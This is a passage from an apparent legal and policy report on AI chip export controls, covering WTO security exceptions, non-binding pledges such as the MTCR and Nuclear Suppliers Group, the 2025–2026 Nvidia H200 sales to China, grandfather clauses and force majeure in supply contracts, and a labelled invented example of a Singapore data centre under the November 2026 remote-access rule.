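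China would have to show little more than that the controls exist and single it out. The outcome would then depend on Article XXI. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, in the *American Journal of International Law*, quotes BIS's 2022 justification that advanced chips help China to design nuclear weapons, build autonomous military systems and monitor its citizens. The first two reasons plainly involve defence interests and would probably meet the plausibility requirement, but the US government would first have to prove an emergency.

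It could avoid that by relying on the clause about supplying a military establishment, which also applies in peacetime. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* defends this clause as the proper basis for peacetime export controls, if the government proves that the goods are traded for military use. A ban on selling chips to the Chinese army would pass easily. A licence requirement for every chip above a certain TPP is harder to defend, because it also covers chips used for civilian purposes such as customer-service chatbots. The word "indirectly" in the clause helps the government's case, since a commercial data centre may rent computing power to the army, but a panel would still want evidence that this happens.

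China has good reasons not to take the case further. The United States could avoid a final ruling by appealing any defeat. China also restricts exports of critical minerals, and may want a broad security exception for itself. In the Russian case, Chinese lawyers accepted that panels could review the exception but urged extreme caution, according to Weiler and colleagues' extracts.

### Whether a pledge strengthens the defence

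Article XXI(c) covers only actions taken under UN Charter obligations, so a pledge does not qualify, because signing one creates no obligation. A binding Security Council resolution could qualify. Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges states to control materials and equipment related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which it defines partly by reference to multilateral "arrangements" and national control lists. A government might therefore cite the resolution to defend refusing to supply chips to a weapons laboratory, but it could hardly use it to defend a general limit on China's AI industry.

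Under the rest of Article XXI, a pledge can serve as evidence that a security concern is genuine. If ten governments have said that a technology would give hostile actors a military advantage, a panel is less likely to think that one of them invented the danger to protect its industry. The pledge would be stronger evidence if its text named the danger and the governments had controlled exports of the same items.

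The San Francisco Declaration could also weaken a national security defence, because it cites economic security and "undue economic leverage" alongside military risks. The Russia panel understood essential security interests more narrowly, as protecting a country's territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. It said that relabelling trade interests as security interests would be an obvious example of bad faith. A government facing a WTO complaint would do better to quote the declaration's words about military and intelligence advantage.

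### Large drones and the Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows how a government can get around a pledge that asks it to refuse exports. Its 35 members coordinate exports of missiles, drones and related technology through non-binding guidelines. The strictest category includes complete systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members promise "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these systems, whatever their purpose. The guidelines allow such exports only on rare occasions and after binding assurances from the buyer's government. They allow no exports of factories that make these systems. The decision on other sales remains "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

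The founding members wrote these rules in 1987 for nuclear missiles, but the thresholds also cover large surveillance and attack drones. The American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, can carry about 1,700 kilograms and fly far more than 300 kilometres. For years the United States sold armed drones only to a few close allies, while China, which is not a member, sold its own to several countries in the Middle East.

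The United States first proposed loosening the guidelines for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, a change that would have covered the Reaper but not most cruise missiles. The regime works by consensus, and the members did not agree. In July 2020 the White House announced that the United States would use its national discretion to treat some of these slower drones as if they belonged to the less restricted category. This removed the presumption of denial for those drones without changing the guidelines. In November the administration told Congress that it planned to sell up to 18 of a newer Reaper model to the United Arab Emirates for about $3 billion, though negotiations later stalled.

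In September 2025 the State Department went further and announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of crewed military aircraft, instead of treating the drones as missiles for licensing purposes. Officials still have to consider the buyer and the risk of misuse, but they no longer start from a presumption of denial.

American officials presented both changes as ways of implementing the guidelines, and the words "sole and sovereign judgement" give that claim some support. But if a member may decide that a drone above the threshold is not a missile system, the presumption binds it only while it chooses to comply. The pledge still had an effect for about three decades, and the United States sought an amendment before acting alone. The pledge stopped restraining American exports once selling became more important to Washington and a competitor outside the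 regime was taking the customers.

### The decision to sell the H200

Allowing exports of the Nvidia H200 took fewer steps because no pledge contained a presumption that had to be overcome. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China, reversing several years of restrictions. The announcement followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to *Tech Times*, the same terms would extend to AMD and Intel. The January 2026 rule put the decision into the licensing policy through the case-by-case review and conditions described earlier.

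Trump also wanted 25% of the proceeds for the US government. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, so a direct charge would have been open to challenge. The administration used an import tariff instead. The chips pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. The government charges the 25% when they enter the US, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* describe.

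By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo, to buy chips. Each could buy up to 75,000, Tech Times reports, but no chips had arrived. The Chinese government had advised companies to hold back their orders, partly because it suspected that someone might tamper with chips routed through the United States. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that Chinese companies were trying to keep their investment with domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

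Nvidia's H200 exports to China stayed small over the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) makes clear that he was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland. In August ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries that Beijing had approved under its own case-by-case import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips were to stay in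 Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed Hopper products, which include the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If the tariff applied to the whole amount, it raised about $600 million. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, so Nvidia had probably not recorded most of the 600,000 as sales in that quarter.

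On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing's import limits are an obvious explanation, but the product's age may be another. *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, from the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, quotes her as telling CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the H200 anywhere. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips.

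As far as public reports show, Washington had not withdrawn its approvals. It had just tightened other controls, including those on remote access to chips, but Trump still appeared to favour selling less advanced chips when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. So Beijing made the decisions that kept most H200s out of mainland China, for reasons unrelated to any pledge.

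### The case for selling and the case against

Supporters of the sales argue that a ban helps Huawei. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from its Chinese competitors, which can then spend the revenue on developing better chips. China is home to about half of the world's AI developers, according to Tech Times, and Nvidia once held about 95% of the Chinese market for advanced chips. Kessler defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The H200 is an older chip, so the United States would keep its best hardware for itself and its partners.

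Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objects that every chip Nvidia sells to China is one an American company cannot have, so the sales shrink the US lead in AI. The January rule's cap on shipments to China is meant to address this, but it is generous, at half of what US customers receive. If US customers bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, and that much computing power could matter a good deal even if each chip were two generations old.

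The events of 2026 weaken the argument for sales more than its supporters admit. Selling chips was supposed to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but Beijing limited imports to avoid that dependence. Those limits also mean that the sales have so far done less harm than McGuire feared. American permission to sell the chips still gives Beijing an advantage, because it can admit them while its own industry is short of chips and shut them out later.

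Others think that both sides overrate chips. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that smuggling and more efficient software will largely defeat hardware controls on their own. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models with limited computing power. DeepSeek's success shows that the controls did not stop Chinese progress, but they may still have slowed it, since nobody knows what the company would have built with more chips. Chatham House also makes a criticism more relevant to pledges, that Washington's changes of course leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unsure which policy they are supposed to support. A government has less reason to give up sales for a common cause if its leading partner may soon start selling.

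### Whether the sales break any US commitment

The H200 sales do not appear to breach any published US pledge on AI technology, because neither AI declaration contains a promise to refuse a licence and the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves licensing decisions to each participating government.

Critics can find their best argument in the December 2025 version of the Pax Silica text, which referred to undue access by "countries or entities of concern". The United States could reply that access under conditions it set was not undue. The first members signed several days after Trump had announced the sales. Partners may fairly call the sales inconsistent with the group's purpose, but this is a political complaint.

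The arrangement is more vulnerable under trade law. In the 1996 Information Technology Agreement, the United States promised not to charge tariffs on semiconductors, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% tariff on the H200. The cap on shipments to China is the kind of export limit that Article XI forbids. Washington would presumably defend both on national security grounds, but a panel might ask why a security risk becomes acceptable once the government collects a 25% tariff. China is not well placed to object, because Article XI also covers import restrictions, and Beijing would have to justify its own limits on the same chips.

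## Contracts signed before the restriction

When a government restricts an export, some companies will already have signed contracts to supply the item. The government can exempt those contracts with a grandfather clause, set a deadline for completing them, or stop deliveries immediately. Neither AI declaration mentions existing contracts, so a signatory breaks no promise whether it lets its companies complete old orders or cancels them immediately.

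Governments have dealt with contracts more explicitly in other pledges. Exempting existing contracts makes a pledge easier to join, because a government does not have to break its companies' deals or pay for the resulting losses. It can also let much of the trade continue for years.

### Nuclear sales to India and Pakistan

In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its non-binding guidelines. Its members would supply reactors and fuel to a country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only if international inspectors could check all of that country's nuclear material. India and Pakistan did not accept such inspections. The condition does not apply to "agreements or contracts" drawn up on or before 3 April 1992. For governments that joined the group later, the condition applies only to agreements or contracts drawn up after they joined.

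Russia relied on this clause to build two large reactors at Kudankulam in southern India. The Soviet Union had agreed to supply them in 1988, but the project stalled when the country collapsed. Russia and India revived it with a supplementary agreement in June 1998, a month after India tested nuclear weapons. The United States objected that this was a new deal, while Russia maintained that it was carrying out the old one. The guidelines gave nobody the power to settle the dispute.

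The condition still seems to have held Russia back. Russia signed no agreement for further reactors at Kudankulam until December 2008, three months after the group exempted India from the condition. It was less careful about fuel. In early 2001 it shipped uranium to India's Tarapur plant, for which it had no contract predating the condition, and justified this under a separate exception for the safe operation of existing reactors. The US State Department said that 32 of the 34 members at a meeting two months earlier had considered the plan inconsistent with Russia's commitments.

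China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan in May 2004, weeks before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the other members accepted that reactor as exempt. Chinese companies have since built two more at Chashma and two near Karachi, and began another at Chashma at the end of 2024. The United States said in 2010 that anything beyond the projects exempted in 2004 would need the group's consent. The usual defence of the later sales is that an earlier framework agreement between China and Pakistan covered them. China has not published a text that would settle whether it did, and Chinese officials have mostly said that the reactors are peaceful and under international safeguards.

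The word "agreements" caused much of this trouble. A contract normally identifies a product, a quantity and a price, whereas a framework agreement can promise decades of cooperation without naming a reactor. Chip companies use similar arrangements, in which a cloud provider signs a general supply agreement and places orders under it for years. If a pledge on chips exempted "agreements", the buyer could keep ordering each new generation of chip under an agreement signed before the restriction. An exemption for firm orders, with quantities and delivery dates, would be much harder to extend to later purchases.

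### Russian arms for Iran

The United States and Russia agreed to a tighter exemption in June 1995, when Vice-President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a confidential understanding about arms sales to Iran. Russia would make no new contracts and would finish the existing ones by 31 December 1999. An annex listed the weapons Russia could still deliver, including T-72 tanks and a Kilo-class submarine. In return, the United States would not sanction Russia for those deliveries and would support its entry into what became the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Clinton administration treated the understanding as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to approve it.

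The list made it hard for Russia to present a new sale as part of an old deal, and the deadline set an end to the exemption. But Russia had not completed the listed deliveries when the deadline passed. The United States could have reconsidered its agreement to withhold sanctions, but imposing them would have given Russia a reason to drop its promise about new contracts too.

In October 2000, near the end of Gore's presidential campaign, American newspapers published details of the understanding. In November, Russia told the United States that it would stop observing the understanding on 1 December. Russia signed a framework agreement on military cooperation with Iran in October 2001.

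The understanding probably held back new Russian contracts with Iran for more than five years. This effect depended on Russia continuing to value good relations with Washington above its sales to Iran. Russia could leave with a few weeks' notice because the understanding was a pledge rather than a treaty. A treaty might also have let Russia withdraw, but treaties usually require a fixed notice period.

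### Colombian coal for Israel

President Gustavo Petro announced in June 2024 that his country would stop selling coal to Israel, which bought more than half of its imported coal from Colombia. A decree in August banned the exports until Israel complied with the International Court of Justice's provisional orders in South Africa's Genocide Convention case over Gaza. The decree exempted shipments that customs had already authorised and exports under contracts signed before the ban.

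Mining companies usually sell coal under multi-year contracts, so the second exemption was large. Coal ships kept sailing to Israel, and by July 2025 Petro was publicly complaining about them.

That month Colombia and South Africa hosted a Bogotá conference of the Hague Group, a set of governments that coordinate measures against Israel over the war. Twelve governments, including Colombia's, pledged to prevent the transfer of arms, military fuel and dual-use items to Israel. They also promised to review public contracts but included no exemption for private ones. In August a second Colombian decree removed the contract exception from the coal ban.

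The timing suggests the pledge helped, but it was probably not the main cause. Power-station coal does not clearly fit any of the pledge's categories, and Petro had wanted a complete ban since 2024. But hosting the conference made the exception embarrassing, because his government was asking others to stop supplying Israel while Colombian coal was still on its way there.

The Colombian case also shows that a grandfather clause protects companies only as long as the government keeps it. A ministry can repeal a clause in its own decree, and a clause in a pledge gives companies no rights. After the second decree, mining companies that had planned around the first had to rely on their sales contracts, and on any investment treaty that covered them, for protection.

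### When a restriction excuses the seller

A seller that fails to deliver normally owes the buyer damages. If the government has refused an export licence, the seller may be excused, depending mainly on the contract and the law that governs it.

Most large supply contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when a listed event beyond its control prevents performance. The list often includes acts of government and sometimes export licences. A seller that relies on the clause usually has to notify the buyer promptly and take reasonable steps to overcome the problem. A chip seller would therefore have to apply for the licence and answer the licensing authority's questions before it could rely on a refusal. Many clauses also let either party end the contract if the obstacle lasts longer than a set number of months.

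Without such a clause, a contract under English law may end through frustration, which happens when an event after signing makes performance illegal, impossible or radically different from what the parties agreed. Higher costs are not enough. Frustration ends the contract automatically. Legislation in England and Singapore then lets the buyer recover money it has paid, though a court may let the seller keep some of it to cover expenses.

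A seller can lose this protection by promising outright to obtain an export licence. In a 1957 English case, a Finnish company had sold ants' eggs for delivery as soon as it obtained a licence, which it called a formality. The Finnish authorities refused the licence. The judge held that the company had promised outright to obtain one and had to pay damages. If it had promised only to make reasonable efforts, the buyer would have borne the loss.

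American law on the sale of goods is somewhat kinder to sellers. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, excuses a seller in either of two situations:

- an event has made performance impracticable, and both parties had assumed when they signed that it would not happen;
- the seller has complied in good faith with a foreign or domestic government regulation or order, even one that later proves invalid.

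The second suits export controls because a seller can obey a rule that may be invalid without waiting for a court to test it. The seller must still tell the buyer about the delay. If the restriction cuts off only part of the seller's supply, the seller must divide the rest fairly among its customers. The parties can also agree to stricter terms, so an American seller that guarantees it will get a licence may be no better off than the Finnish egg exporter.

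The phrase "foreign or domestic" matters for chips because companies often assemble servers outside the United States. US controls can forbid a shipment from Taiwan to Singapore even when Taiwanese law allows it. Under English law, illegality excuses a seller most readily when performance breaks the law that governs the contract or the law of the place where the seller must perform. A US rule might not belong to either, so a seller shipping from Taiwan under an English-law contract would want a force majeure clause that mentions US export controls.

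### Whether a pledge alone could excuse a seller

Suppose BIS has licensed the 125 servers for the Chinese operator in the earlier example. The seller then finds a customer who will pay more, and tells the operator it can no longer deliver because the United States has signed the San Francisco Declaration. This excuse would almost certainly fail. The declaration is addressed to governments and requires nothing of the seller. It does not make delivery illegal, and the seller's licence expressly permits delivery. Even if the contract lists "acts of government" as an excuse for non-delivery, signing the declaration did not prevent the seller from delivering.

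By contrast, official pressure on a particular company may excuse a delay if the contract covers government action. In 1976 a US appeals court considered Eastern Air Lines' claim against McDonnell Douglas over jets delivered late during the Vietnam War. Officials had pressed manufacturers to put military orders first, mostly without issuing formal directives. The contract excused delays caused by government action, and the court held that this could include informal demands because the government could legally compel a company that refused.

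A second appeals court reached a similar result in 1993. The US government had pressed Harris, a maker of radio equipment, to stop selling to Iran, and Harris agreed. Its Swedish distributor sued, arguing that Harris had complied voluntarily. The court found that Harris had no real choice and applied the force majeure clause in the distributor's contract.

A pledge could therefore lead to a valid excuse if officials used it to press a named company and could have forced that company to comply. The company would want the request in writing. Malaysia provided a close modern example in November 2026, after the United States put the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the Malaysian trade ministry had an agency tell data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. An operator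 that ended one of these leases could point to a specific government notice, which would support its excuse much better than a declaration would. A legal order would be safer still, since a court might ask what the ministry could have done to an operator that ignored the notice.

Companies that follow a pledge also lack a protection that sanctions law often provides. The EU's sanctions on Russia, for example, bar Russian parties from enforcing claims over contracts that the sanctions have disrupted. A company that stops a delivery because of a pledge has to defend itself under ordinary contract law.

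An existing pledge may make it harder for a seller to excuse a later failure to deliver. Under the first part of section 2-615, the seller has to show that the parties assumed the event would not happen, which is more difficult if their governments had already announced that they meant to keep such technology from hostile buyers. A company signing a chip contract after November 2026 would be wise to state who bears the risk of a refused or revoked licence.

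### When a government owes compensation

Excusing the seller only moves the loss to the buyer. Either party may try to recover its loss from the government that caused it, but has little chance of succeeding in the United States. 15 CFR 750.8, which lets BIS revoke a licence without notice, does not provide for compensation.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but courts have read this narrowly for trade licences. In 1994 President Clinton banned imports of Chinese weapons and ammunition, and the government revoked permits that B-West Imports and other companies already held. The companies argued that the law allowed officials to license such imports but not to ban them, and that revoking the permits took their property. In *B-West Imports* (1996) a federal appeals court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the importers had no property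 right in continuing to import, because they had entered a closely regulated business and held permits that the government could revoke.

That case was about imports of weapons, but the reasoning applies at least as well to chip exporters, whose licences are expressly revocable from the start. Losing a contract does not entitle them to compensation either. During the First World War, the US government took over a steelmaker's entire output, and a company called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, so it owed Omnia nothing.

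A foreign investor may do better if a treaty protects it. In 2005 an Indian start-up, Devas, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency. In February 2011 the Indian cabinet decided to cancel the deal, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence and other public purposes, and Antrix declared force majeure. Devas won an award of $562.5 million against Antrix in a commercial arbitration. Its foreign shareholders brought separate claims against India under investment treaties.

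The two treaty tribunals treated the security defence differently. The treaty with Mauritius allowed India to take action "directed to" protecting its essential security interests. The tribunal there found that India had reserved 60% of the spectrum for such purposes, accepted the defence for that share, and held India liable for taking the rest. The treaty with Germany excused only measures that were necessary for security. The tribunal there held India liable to Deutsche Telekom because the cabinet had mixed military needs with civilian ones. The awards were about $111 million and $93 million respectively, before interest.

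Collecting the money has been slow. India's Supreme Court upheld the winding-up of Devas for fraud in 2022, and a Delhi court set aside the commercial award later that year. Investors have tried to enforce the awards in several other countries, including the United States, where in June 2025 the Supreme Court revived an attempt to enforce the commercial award.

A chip buyer would have a weaker claim than the Devas investors. Those investors had put money into a business in India, and an Indian state company had signed the contract. A foreign buyer of American servers usually has a contract with a private company and no relevant investment in the United States. A government that cancelled a deal to comply with the San Francisco Declaration would also face the same difficulty as it would at the WTO, because the declaration mixes military dangers with economic advantage.

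Governments sometimes cancel a sale and repay the buyer even when the rules would have let the sale continue. The EU's 2014 arms embargo on Russia exempted contracts made before 1 August of that year, so France could lawfully have delivered two Mistral warships that Russia had ordered in 2011. After months of pressure from allies, France decided not to deliver them, and in 2015 it agreed to return about €950 million to Russia. Egypt then bought the ships, which covered most of the cost. Because the contract was exempt, France could not cite EU law as its reason for cancelling.

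### The revocation of ASML's licence in 2024

The Netherlands, Japan and the United States reached an understanding on chipmaking tools in 2023. Dutch controls on ASML's more advanced immersion machines began that September, but the government had licensed some deliveries to China for the rest of the year. On 1 January 2024 ASML announced that the government had recently revoked part of a licence for two models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The company said the decision affected a small number of customers in China and would not materially change its 2023 results.

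Bloomberg reported that US officials had asked for some of these shipments to stop before the licence ran out. Since the understanding is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it covered deliveries already licensed. China's foreign ministry urged the Netherlands to respect contracts and market principles, but it had no obvious way to reverse the decision.

Dutch law is more generous to companies than American law in such cases. Under rules that took effect on the day of ASML's announcement, a public authority that causes damage while lawfully using its powers must compensate a person who suffers disproportionately, but only for the part of the damage that exceeds normal social or business risk. A company cannot recover a loss if it had accepted the risk.

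ASML would have struggled to meet that test because the government had announced the controls nine months earlier, only a few machines were involved, and other customers were waiting for similar ones. ASML is not known to have made a claim. A small supplier with one large Chinese customer might have a stronger case, so the Dutch government has a financial reason to let such contracts run out instead of revoking the licences.

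### The transition terms of the November 2026 rule

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips gives existing contracts very little protection. Since 19 November, companies have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. They also need one for any data centre abroad that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule has no grandfather clause for signed orders, only a shorter allowance for goods in transit and another for services that data centres already provide.

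A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that shipments en route on the publication date could continue without a new licence if they were completed within 30 days, by 19 December. A server still in a factory did not qualify, even if the buyer had paid for it. US rules have often made this distinction. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* describes an allowance from April 2024 for goods that were on the dock, aboard a carrier or on their way to a port "pursuant to actual orders". This allowance required a genuine order but covered only goods that had already left.

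Data centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing power to the restricted companies can continue for 90 days, until 17 February 2027. After that, they must obtain a licence to continue or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Whole businesses depend on this term, but it is vague. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant" here or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the 12 million threshold to apply. The missing prohibition may matter more for contracts. If BIS has not forbidden the existing service, a data centre that cuts off its Chinese customer is protecting its own future supply of chips rather than complying with a ban. The customer could then argue that nothing prevented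 the data centre from performing the contract.

Many operators had good reason to think such contracts were lawful. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A company might use that history to argue that BIS exceeded its powers, though such challenges rarely succeed. Under section 2-615, a seller that obeyed the rule in good faith would still be excused even if a court later struck the rule down.

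BIS has also reinterpreted some past deals. Since 2023 it has required a licence for advanced chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in China, and most companies took this to mean chips that such an entity would own or hold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's view that the phrase has always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company was its "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of its computing power. BIS says companies in violation should report themselves.

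The National Law Review (2026) treats BIS's reinterpretation of its rules as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deals contestable. The companies' best defence to a penalty would be that BIS did not give fair notice of the prohibition, since it had told the industry for years that computing services were outside its rules. A data centre with one dominant Chinese customer gets no exemption for its earlier deal, because BIS considers that deal to have been unlawful when the parties made it.

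### A worked example: a half-filled data centre in Singapore

The companies and commercial figures in this example are invented. A Singapore-owned operator has ordered 400 servers, each with eight H100s, from an American manufacturer at $300,000 per server, or $120 million in total. The manufacturer ships from the United States and must deliver the servers to the operator's building in Singapore. The operator pays 25% in advance and the rest on delivery.

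By 19 November 2026, half the servers have arrived and the operator has paid for them in full. A Chinese company rents 96 of these 200 and has a contract for another 96 when the rest arrive. Singaporean businesses rent the others. The undelivered servers are in three places:

| Servers | Position on 19 November | Result under the 30-day allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | At sea, due on 10 December | May be delivered without a new licence |
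| 10 | At sea, due on 22 December | Three days too late, so a licence is needed |
| 160 | In the factory | No allowance, so a licence is needed |

The manufacturer, as exporter, has to apply for a license for the 170 servers. The National Law Review reports that BIS will review applications for Singapore case by case, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with the agency. The operator's order therefore depends partly on its government's conduct, which it cannot control, but it can tell the manufacturer who its customers are. If the operator declines, BIS will presume the manufacturer knows that the servers are for a restricted use.

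The 90-day term applies to the service that the operator already provides. One server has a TPP of 126,656, so the 96 that the Chinese company rents total about 12.16 million, just over the threshold. The operator can apply for a licence, but it may not get an answer in time. BIS's own 90-day limit excludes time spent on several kinds of inquiry, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting on 17 February. The rule requires data centres to obtain the licence within the 90 days, although A&O Shearman refers in one place to a 90-day "application window".

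A cheaper option is for the operator to cut the Chinese company from 96 servers to 94, which lowers the total to about 11.91 million. At a rent of $120,000 per server per year, the operator would lose $240,000 a year. It should still ask BIS to confirm that this cut is enough, since the rule does not define a "significant volume" of existing service. It must also persuade the customer to accept fewer servers than it had agreed to rent.

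If the Chinese company instead rented 120 of the first 200 servers, or 60%, and the manufacturer knew about the arrangement, the manufacturer would have needed a licence from the beginning on BIS's reading. Even the 30 servers due on 10 December might then lose their protection, because the allowance covers only shipments that previously needed no licence or qualified for an exception.

Suppose BIS refuses a licence for the 170 servers. If New York law governs the contract and the contract does not guarantee a licence, the manufacturer can rely on section 2-615 and owes the operator no damages for failing to deliver. Under Singapore law, it would rely on its force majeure clause or on frustration, probably with the same outcome, because US law forbids the shipment from leaving the United States and the ten late servers from completing their journey. The operator keeps and pays for the 230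 servers that have arrived.

The loss then falls as follows:

| Item | Amount | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of 170 servers | $51 million in revenue | The manufacturer, until it resells them |
| Advance payment for those servers | $12.75 million | The manufacturer returns it, perhaps less some expenses |
| Rent from 170 servers | $20.4 million a year | The operator |
| Unused share of an $8 million annual electricity contract | $3.4 million a year | The operator |
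| Interest on a $100 million loan at 8% | $8 million a year | The operator, with fewer servers to earn it |

The manufacturer's loss may be small, because it can sell the servers to someone else. It could send them to an American-owned data centre in Singapore without the new country licence, as long as it filed the monthly reports and the data centre did not sell too much computing power to Chinese companies. If it had to cut the price by 5%, it would lose $2.55 million.

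The operator suffers most because its other contracts are still lawful. The power company can supply the electricity and the bank has already lent the money, so the operator must still pay both, even without the servers. The operator could have protected itself by making those contracts depend on an export licence, though the bank would probably have charged more. If the delivery terms had let the manufacturer complete delivery by loading the servers in the United States, the operator might owe the full $3 million for the ten that arrived too late.

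Neither company is likely to get compensation from the US government. *Omnia* and *B-West* are precedents against the manufacturer. The free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore does not help the operator, because it protects Singaporean investments in the United States and the operator's building is in Singapore. The San Francisco Declaration, which both governments signed four days before the rule took effect, does not help the operator either, because the signatories did not promise to keep each other's companies supplied.

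### Losses before any licence refusal

Companies began to lose business within days of the rule. Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report reproduced in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence while the 90 days were running.

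One affected company was Aolani, a Singapore cloud provider that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance. Bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. Lenders can react to the risk of a refusal long before BIS decides on an application, so an operator may run out of money while it waits.

The halt also raises a harder contract question than the invented example. A server maker may not ship to a Singapore-owned buyer without a licence, so a delay while it applies for one should be excusable. But if Nvidia holds back chips for longer than the licensing process requires, or stops shipments that need no licence, a buyer could argue that Nvidia's caution, not the rule, caused the delay. The Wall Street Journal expected shipments to resume after Nvidia tightened its checks on business partners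 in the region, according to Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático*. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, could not confirm the halt on 27 November but said the government was contacting local businesses about the rule's effects, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026).

In Malaysia, electricity contracts may prove especially costly. A former manager of a data-centre project there told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved large amounts of power ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients. They accepted penalties for unused power because they expected larger profits. He also thought that up to half of the future data-centre capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never be built. These claims come from one anonymous source, who spoke in the first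 week, before anyone knew how many licences BIS would grant.

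## What makes states comply when no court can order it

A government that breaks a pledge on exports may face consequences outside court. Its partners can stop keeping their own promises, or trust it less in later negotiations. The United States can cut the country's companies off from American chips, software and machine parts. A government may also refuse a sale simply because it considers the buyer dangerous, in which case it would probably have refused without any pledge.

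### Reciprocity and reputation

Under reciprocity, each state keeps its promise as long as the others keep theirs. How well this works depends on what a state would lose if cooperation ended, and on how likely its partners are to find out it cheated.

In a hypothetical case, a Dutch company could earn €200 million from a sale that Japan has refused to let its own company make. The Dutch government values Japan's restraint on similar sales at €30 million a year, and expects to lose that restraint permanently if Japan discovers the sale. At a discount rate of 5%, €30 million a year forever is worth 30 ÷ 0.05 = €600 million today. If Japan is certain to find out, the sale costs three times what it earns. If the chance is only 25%, the expected loss is €150 million and the sale is worth making. The break-even chance is one in three. Wassenaar denial notices can arrive late or leave out the buyer's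 name, which matters because it can push the chance of discovery below that level.

A state that retaliates by loosening its own security controls also harms itself. If the Netherlands sold a machine and Japan responded by approving a sale of its own, the buyer would have two machines instead of one. Governments therefore tend to retaliate in another field, such as market access.

Breaking a promise hurts a state through its reputation only if other governments learn of it and change how they treat that state. The American scholars George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, so unreliability on one subject may do little harm to its reputation on others. The history of Pax Silica fits their argument. President Trump approved H200 sales to China days before the launch, yet signatories grew from seven to 25 by August 2026. Governments that doubted Washington's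 consistency on chips evidently still wanted the other benefits of membership.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

Access to American technology gives Washington a stronger hold over its partners than either reciprocity or reputation. Export law ordinarily covers goods that leave a country's own territory. The United States extends its controls to goods made abroad in two ways:

- **By content.** A foreign product falls under US controls if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. For some items BIS sets the share at zero, so a single part is enough.
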